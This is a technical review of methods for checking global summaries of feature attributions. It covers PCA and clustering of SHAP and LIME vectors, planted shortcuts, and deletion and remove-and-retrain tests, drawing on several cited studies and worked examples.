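PCA on all six columns gives three components. The first explains 43 per cent of the variance and separates class 3 from the other two classes. The second and third explain 29 per cent each, so any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane is equally valid. The second component could separate the two routes, or it could put both routes at the same point and separate classes 1 and 2 instead. A plot of all three components would always show the routes, but it is a matter of chance whether a plot of the first two does.

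If the analyst explained only the predicted class, both routes would have the attributions (0.25, 0.25). PCA could not separate them even with three components, and neither could clustering. The same is true of the original formulas if their weaker terms are ignored, because reversing both signs swaps classes 1 and 2 and leaves the probability of class 3 unchanged. Lin and Fukuyama could find the routes because they kept the SHAP values for every class. Dhaubhadel and colleagues explained only the predicted class in the cancer study, so their plots could have missed such a distinction.

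PCA can also miss planted groups when something else varies more. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) shows this on raw data with 400 points, 30 features and four groups. Each of the first ten features separates one pair of groups from the other by 6 units, and each of the next ten separates the groups within each pair by 3 units. The last ten are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The leading components of ordinary PCA capture the noise because every direction in it has a variance of 100, compared with 91 for the direction that best separates the pairs and 23.5 for the direction that separates the groups within them.

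The paper's alternative uses a second dataset to discount irrelevant variation, and it separates all four groups at a suitable setting. PCA on attributions is less affected by noise that the model ignores, but a feature the model uses can still hide the groups if its attributions vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

### Digits and Alzheimer's disease

Lin and Fukuyama repeated their analysis on handwritten digits, with 20,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. The most accurate model didn't have the clearest clusters. XGBoost was 96 per cent accurate, and its SHAP vectors formed clusters that corresponded to the digits. A convolutional neural network, which detects strokes and edges wherever they appear, was 98 per cent accurate, but only its vectors for 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed separate clusters. The other six digits merged into one. The decision tree was 80 per cent accurate, and its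 vectors again separated by leaf.

The researchers attribute the merging to the same stroke covering different pixels in different images, a familiar problem when pixels are used as columns. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by aligning the digits first.

The third dataset described patients who were cognitively normal, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. The three models had accuracies between 91 and 93 per cent. XGBoost's SHAP vectors formed several subgroups within each diagnosis, while the neural network's showed a separate group of normal patients and a gradual transition from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. This contrast could also come from a difference in the data. The neural network could not handle missing values, so the researchers gave it only the 737 patients with complete records, while XGBoost had 2,422.

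Two of XGBoost's subgroups consisted of patients with Alzheimer's disease, but the model weighted two cognitive tests differently in each. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments aimed at the abilities each test measures might work better in the matching subgroup. The SHAP values don't support this directly, since they show which test scores led the model to its diagnosis, not what caused the illness or how a patient would respond to treatment. Nobody knows the correct subgroups for these patients, so success in the simulation cannot confirm that the ones found here are right.

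### The number of groups and duplicated signals

Two other simulations recovered planted groups, but these were easier to find because they already differed in the raw data, whereas Lin and Fukuyama's two routes were invisible there. *ExplainReduce* (2025) used four groups of points, each with its own linear formula, and selected a few local explanations that closely matched the four formulas. *FADEx* (2026) used three groups of 250, 500 and 1,250 points. Clustering the attribution vectors recovered the groups and the features that defined them, although these attributions explained the points' positions in a UMAP plot, not a model's predictions.

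Clustering can keep the planted groups apart and still return the wrong number of clusters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks and clustered them by attribution. This produced seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task. Some of the extra clusters matched variants of a task, such as prompts about two or three people.

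Correlated features can also increase the number of distinct explanations. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, planted two copies of one signal in synthetic data, and this alone produced several. Bensmail also fitted 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Models with strong and weak penalties on large weights differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. When Bensmail replaced the genes with their principal components, which are uncorrelated, the explanations formed a single group. This suggests that correlation caused the differences, although the replacement also discarded much of the data.

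In this study, each row of the table is the average explanation for one model rather than the explanation for one example. The study therefore does not test whether groups of examples, such as the two routes, could still be recovered if the features were correlated. In a useful control, Bensmail shuffled the labels so that there was no real relationship to learn, and the procedure still found two clusters on average.

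### Shortcuts the user already suspects

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text classifiers. They added new words to film reviews and online comments and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single word, and in another it depended on the order of two words.

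They confirmed that the models had learned the rule. On test texts containing the shortcut, models trained with it were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained without it were correct half of the time. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted words highest. Some popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts.

The methods can also disagree. In one film review, the name "eastwood" had the highest score of any word by the length of its gradient, but the lowest by gradient × input and by LIME. An attribution matrix of the same reviews could therefore look quite different depending on the method. The shortcut based on word order is a further problem for PCA, because a matrix with one column per word does not record the order and could at best show that the model relies on both words.

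Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it then moved more than 85 per cent of these images to the cue's class. A model counted as normal only if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

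The next table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age. The numbers measure how similar two heatmaps look, and 1 means identical. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the tag, tagged images, against a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
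| Normal model, tagged images, against a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| The two models on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Someone who suspects that a model relies on the tag will see it highlighted in the heatmaps of tagged images. However, the heatmaps of the normal model, which ignores the tag, also highlight it to some extent. A highlighted cue therefore needs a further check, such as removing it and running the model again. No method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

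### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The last row of the table represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the shortcut to such a user. By their own scale, the two models' heatmaps are only weakly similar for three of the four methods. But a user normally has only one of the models, and nothing in its heatmaps of untagged images suggests a tag.

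They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating of a model that relied on a planted cue was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept named in advance affects the output.

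Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise from the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.996. They instead trained a second classifier to judge from an explanation whether the model used a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, and held back 30 of each for testing.

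On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time with integrated gradients, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did almost as well on images that came from other classes and did not contain the cue, although people could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On flat shapes, its overall accuracy was between 72 and 83 per cent.

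The result shows that attributions can contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. It does not show that an analyst could find an unknown shortcut this way, because the second classifier had learned from 70 models with the same cue. PCA has no such labelled examples to learn from. The second classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images instead of reliance on the cue itself.

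An analyst who pools attributions from the training data is in a better position than the user in the last row of the table, because the matrix includes examples with the cue even if nobody has noticed it. Anders and colleagues tested this situation with coloured digits, and clustering exposed most but not all of the planted colours. Their PCA-based score on activations found a planted backdoor perfectly. But in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which used the same image collection, the same kind of score did little better than guessing when half of the images in the target class carried the backdoor.

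The paper does not explain this failure. One possible cause is that the score is the squared distance from the average, and two groups of equal size lie equally far from their common average. But in the experiment by Anders and colleagues, about half of the relevant images also carried the backdoor, so the even split cannot be the whole explanation.

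## Deletion tests and comparisons of global summaries

Most trained models have no planted rule that a summary should recover, so researchers can delete the features ranked highest in the summary and measure how far the model's output falls, or compare the summary with others of the same model. As before, worked examples without a named source are original.

### Three ways to pool LIME scores

In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) compared three formulas for ranking words from a table of LIME scores and found that they can rank the same words quite differently. In each formula, Wᵢⱼ is the LIME attribution of word j in document i.

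*Global LIME importance* is the score that Ribeiro and colleagues use in submodular pick:

I_LIME(j) = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

*Average importance* divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has an attribution:

I_avg(j) = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (number of documents with Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0)

*Homogeneity-weighted importance* favours words whose attributions belong mostly to one class. It computes the global LIME importance of the word within each class and divides by the sum over classes, which gives shares p_cj. The entropy of these shares is low if one class dominates and high if the word is spread over many classes:

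H_j = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj

I_H(j) = [ 1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ] · I_LIME(j)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

The next table applies the formulas to three words in an invented collection of film reviews with two classes. The attributions of "the" are spread evenly over both classes, and the other two words occur only in negative reviews.

| Word | Documents | Attribution in each | Global LIME | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
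|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0 |
| awful | 10 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| dire | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Global LIME importance ranks "the" first because a thousand tiny attributions add up to more than ten large ones. Taking the square root of the sum does not change the order, and neither would dividing the sum by the total number of documents. Mean absolute attribution therefore ranks words in the same order as global LIME importance, so a test of one ranking also tests the other.

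The average has a different weakness. It puts "dire" first on the strength of a single LIME score, which may be mostly sampling noise.

PCA is less likely to favour common words, because variance depends on squared attributions. If the collection has 2,000 reviews, the column for "awful" has a variance of 0.0008 and the column for "the" only 0.000025.

### Deleting words in global order

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings on two classifiers. One sorted 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews into positive and negative with 85 per cent accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75 per cent accuracy.

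For each test document, they deleted the word with the highest global rank, then the next, and so on up to K words. Their measure averages the fall in the probability of the originally predicted class over all the steps:

AOPC_global = average over documents of [ 1/(K + 1) · Σₖ ( f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ) ) ]

where x⁰ is the original document, xᵏ is the document after k deletions, and k runs from 0 to K. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after one deletion and to 0.5 after two, the document's value at K = 2 is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3, or 0.23. A higher value indicates a better ranking.

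Global LIME importance did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. Averaging and homogeneity weighting did clearly better on both tasks, with much larger falls at the start. Averaging was slightly ahead on the reviews, while homogeneity weighting led by a wider margin on the newsgroup posts. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that with 20 classes, a word that is decisive for one topic also occurs in posts about others, where its low attributions pull down its average.

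However, the measure favours averages. It deletes words within one document at a time, so the best ranking predicts a word's effect per occurrence. A test that deleted a single word from the whole collection and added up the changes might favour totals. If the LIME scores in the table are accurate, deleting "the" everywhere changes the outputs by 10 in total, and deleting "awful" everywhere changes them by 4.

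All three formulas also ignore the sign of an attribution. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class gets a high rank, but deleting it raises that class's probability and so lowers the measured value.

### What a single ranking hides

The same problem affects tables of ordinary measurements. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) computed SHAP values for two models and ranked the features by four statistics:

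- mean absolute attribution
- the range, from the lowest attribution to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of examples in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute attributions.

One model used the Adult dataset of 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34 per cent.

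The other model used data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. The white cell count therefore matters for a sizeable group of people, while the range of the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

PCA can exaggerate the importance of a feature like capital gain. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 4 for a fifth of people and zero for everyone else, while a second has an attribution of 0.4 for half of people and −0.4 for the other half. Their mean absolute attributions are 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2 to 1, but their variances are 2.56 and 0.16, a ratio of 16 to 1. If their attributions are uncorrelated, the first principal component consists entirely of the first feature.

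Okeson and colleagues also interviewed people who build such models. All ten participants in a preliminary study used rankings by mean absolute attribution in their work. Seven of them later saw all four rankings for one of the two models. They became less certain of what the model had learned, and most started debugging from disagreements between the rankings. One found a group of patients with unrealistic diastolic blood pressures below 20. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long. The study had no control group, and every participant saw the standard ranking first, so some of the discoveries may have come from spending more time with the data.

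All four rankings summarise the same SHAP values, so their agreement would not show that the model relies on the features they rank highest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP importance with the effect of an intervention, steering each of 116 features from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders express a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The correlation between a feature's global SHAP importance and the size of its steering effect was 0.26 when the SHAP values explained a linear model and 0.28 when they explained a small neural network. In the linear case, the SHAP values did not predict the direction of the effect (−0.05), while the linear model's own weights predicted it moderately well (0.41).

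*From What to How* (2025) ranked units inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and deleted them in the order of that global ranking. Scores that measured how well a unit's direction matched the output did better than energy-based scores, but still fell short because they left out how strongly the unit was active. A good score seems to require both the activation and the model's response to it.

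### Principal relevant component analysis

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) presents principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), a variant of PCA that looks for directions in a network's activations that contribute to the output. Ordinary PCA finds directions in which the activations are large or vary a lot, even if later layers don't use them.

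Let a be the vector of activations at one layer, and let c be the model's response, defined so that aⱼcⱼ is the attribution of neuron j. For gradient × input, c is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. The part of the output attributed to a direction u of length 1 is (uᵀa)(uᵀc). Its average over the examples is

E[(uᵀa)(uᵀc)] = uᵀ E[acᵀ] u = ½ uᵀ E[acᵀ + caᵀ] u

The last step works because uᵀacᵀu and uᵀcaᵀu are equal. Since E[acᵀ + caᵀ] is symmetric, the direction that maximises the average is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For d directions, PRCA takes the first d eigenvectors. If c equals a, the matrix is 2E[aaᵀ], and PRCA gives the same directions as uncentred PCA.

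A layer with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose the first activation has mean 4 and variance 16, the second is always 3, and the output equals the second activation. The response is then c = (0, 1) for every example, and PRCA uses the matrix [ 0 4 ; 4 6 ].

| Method | First component |
|---|---|
| Centred PCA on activations | (1, 0) |
| Uncentred PCA on activations | (0.92, 0.39) |
| PRCA | (0.45, 0.89) |

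PRCA correctly gives the second neuron the larger loading, and the first neuron's variance does not affect the result. But the first neuron's average does, so PRCA still gives that neuron a loading of 0.45 although the output does not depend on it. The component also gets an average attribution of 4, more than the entire output of 3, and the orthogonal direction gets −1. A component with high relevance can therefore include neurons that the model does not use.

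Chormai and colleagues tested the components on image classifiers. For each class, they collected 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images and found a single direction. They then traced the attribution passing through this direction back to the pixels of new images. They removed patches in order of attribution and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's output as patches are removed. Lower values are better because they mean the output fell sooner.

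| Direction used | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Uncentred PCA | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

(LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps in SpRAy.)

PRCA had the lowest value of any single direction in every setting. On NFNet-F0, PCA (6.64) did worse than a random direction (5.46). On ResNet18, the gap between PCA and PRCA was much smaller than the largest error bar (0.42).

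On VGG16-TV with LRP, a single PRCA direction did better than all the activations together. Chormai and colleagues suggest this is because the full set includes inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant parts of the image. Negative attributions may also have another source, since one direction in the two-neuron example gets −1 although the model has no negative weights.

This experiment ran PCA on activations rather than attribution vectors. Each entry of an attribution vector is aⱼcⱼ, which already includes the response, so the poor result on NFNet-F0 does not directly apply to PCA on an attribution matrix. But both kinds of PCA share the weakness of ranking directions by size or spread. In the household savings example, the component with 90 per cent of the attribution variance had no linear relation to the output.

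Disentangled relevant subspace analysis extends the method by splitting the activations into several groups of directions. Chormai and colleagues applied it to the cartons with Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had studied. One of four groups distinguished pictures with the characters from those without, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best SpRAy cluster scored 0.84. Pasting characters into a quarter of the pictures from similar classes lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the group's excess contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points, while retraining the last layer recovered 4.8. This is evidence that the group carries much of the characters' effect on the output.

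### Deleted inputs are unlike real data

A deletion test runs the model on inputs with some features removed or replaced, which may be unlike anything the model has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar pictures rather than from lost information.

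ROAR (remove and retrain) retrains the model after every deletion. In a test on artificial data, only four of the 16 features contained information about the label. When the 12 uninformative features were deleted first, accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features began to be deleted.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading, but the original model probably did rely on the uninformative features. All 16 features shared a strong source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it. For example, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ predicts the signal perfectly. Deleting x₂ ruins the prediction, although x₂ contains no information about the signal. Retraining measures which features contain information that a new model could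 use, not which features the original model relies on.

With text, the result also depends on how the researcher removes a word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing the same random words. In one setting, replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with a mask token, a placeholder used in the language model's earlier training.

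Hase and colleagues accept that when a feature is deleted and the model is held fixed, the deletion clearly causes any change in the output. They object that the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) makes the related point that both global and local explanations get worse when a model's predicted probabilities are unreliable on perturbed inputs.

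The value that replaces a deleted feature can determine which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for a linear model, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score if deleted features are set to zero. If deletion instead adds uniform noise to a feature, plain gradients are best. The investor example from the introduction shows why, since setting an investment to zero has a larger effect for x₁, but adding a dollar has a larger effect for x₂. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure the effects of different changes to the same model's inputs.

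On ImageNet, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods also changed with the replacement value. Insertion tests, which start from a fully replaced image and restore the most important pixels first, gave more stable rankings, but 80 per cent of their score came from images far from the training data. None of the common replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic.

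### Remedies and their limits

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes how retraining can give a good attribution method a bad score. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good method marks the object, and deleting it leaves a hole. The retrained model can then infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the method scores badly. Rong and colleagues fill each hole with noisy estimates from the neighbouring pixels, which makes it harder to detect. With this change, they found that they could skip the retraining, saving up to 99 per cent of the computation.

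Both procedures also give better scores when the deleted pixels form certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71 per cent with the scattered pixels and 28 per cent with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the model. They then blurred real attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model either. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under the method of Rong and colleagues.

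The proof uses two features, of which only the first determines the label, and an attribution map that varies with the model. Replacing this map with a fixed one that always deletes the first feature improves the ROAR score, even though the fixed map contains no information about the model. A global ranking is also a fixed list, at least for features that occur in every example, so it can score well in a deletion test with retraining simply because its features predict the label.

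A third approach is to train the model on inputs with deletions, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on ordinary examples together with copies that had most of their words removed at random. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models handled missing words much better. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 52 points on average, compared with 36 for the specially trained model.

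*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses similar training and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. People can use the resulting model for the task, so the deletion test applies to the model in use rather than a substitute.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead briefly train a copy of the finished model on randomly masked inputs. They then delete only a random part of the top-ranked features, never more than was masked during that training. They tested the measure on good explanations that they had damaged by known amounts, and it ranked these more accurately than earlier measures did. Ordinary deletion scores sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. However, the copy may rely on different features from the original model.

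Deletion tests are limited even when the replacement values are realistic. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion scores do not show whether the network reaches its output by the same internal steps as on the original input. A large fall in the output shows that the deleted features affect it in this test, but the network may process the damaged input in an unusual way.

### How to test a component of attribution vectors

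Nobody appears to have published a deletion test of the components of an attribution matrix. Van der Linden and colleagues used other summaries of such a matrix to choose which words to delete, and Chormai and colleagues tested components of activations. A deletion test for text could combine their designs with the remedies above.

1. Compute the components on one half of the documents and keep the other half for testing.
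2. For each component, choose the test documents with the most extreme scores at one end, and list the words with the largest loadings.
3. Replace these words with a mask token in a model that has seen random masking during training, and record how the score of the predicted class changes.
4. Repeat the test with equally many words chosen in other ways: at random among words of similar frequency, by average importance, and by PCA on the word counts.
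5. Mask the component's words in documents from the other end too. If the component describes how the model treats different documents, the effects should differ.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, uses comparable controls. It deletes inputs in order of attribution, in random order and in order of the size of their values, for both single entries and whole fields such as a weather variable. The ordering by size is an important control for gradient × input, which can rank a feature highly just because its values are large. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists another correction, which divides the change in the output by the size of the change in the input.

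A deletion test shows whether the features in a component matter, but not whether the component combines them correctly. In the savings example, the loadings of the two components differ only in sign. Ranking features by the size of their loadings gives the same order for both, so a deletion test cannot distinguish the component that explains all of the output variance from the one that explains none.

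To test the combination, the analyst has to move an input along the component. If the attributions sum to the output minus a constant, moving the input by δ along a component should change the output by δ times the sum of that component's loadings. In the savings example, this rule correctly predicts no change for the first component and a rise of 1.41δ for the second.

In a nonlinear model, the analyst cannot work out the required input changes from fixed weights. The analyst can instead take two real examples that differ mainly in their scores on one component, copy the values of the features with the largest loadings from one to the other, and rerun both the model and the attribution method. The edited example's score should move most of the way to the score of the example it copied from, and its output should change by the predicted amount. The analyst can also remove a direction inside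 the network, but *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce.

The cancer study leads to two testable predictions. In lung reports beside the rays, masking the rival class's keyword should usually raise the score of the predicted class. In breast reports without any class keyword, masking "breast" and other words that reveal the site should lower the ductal score more than masking the same number of equally common words.
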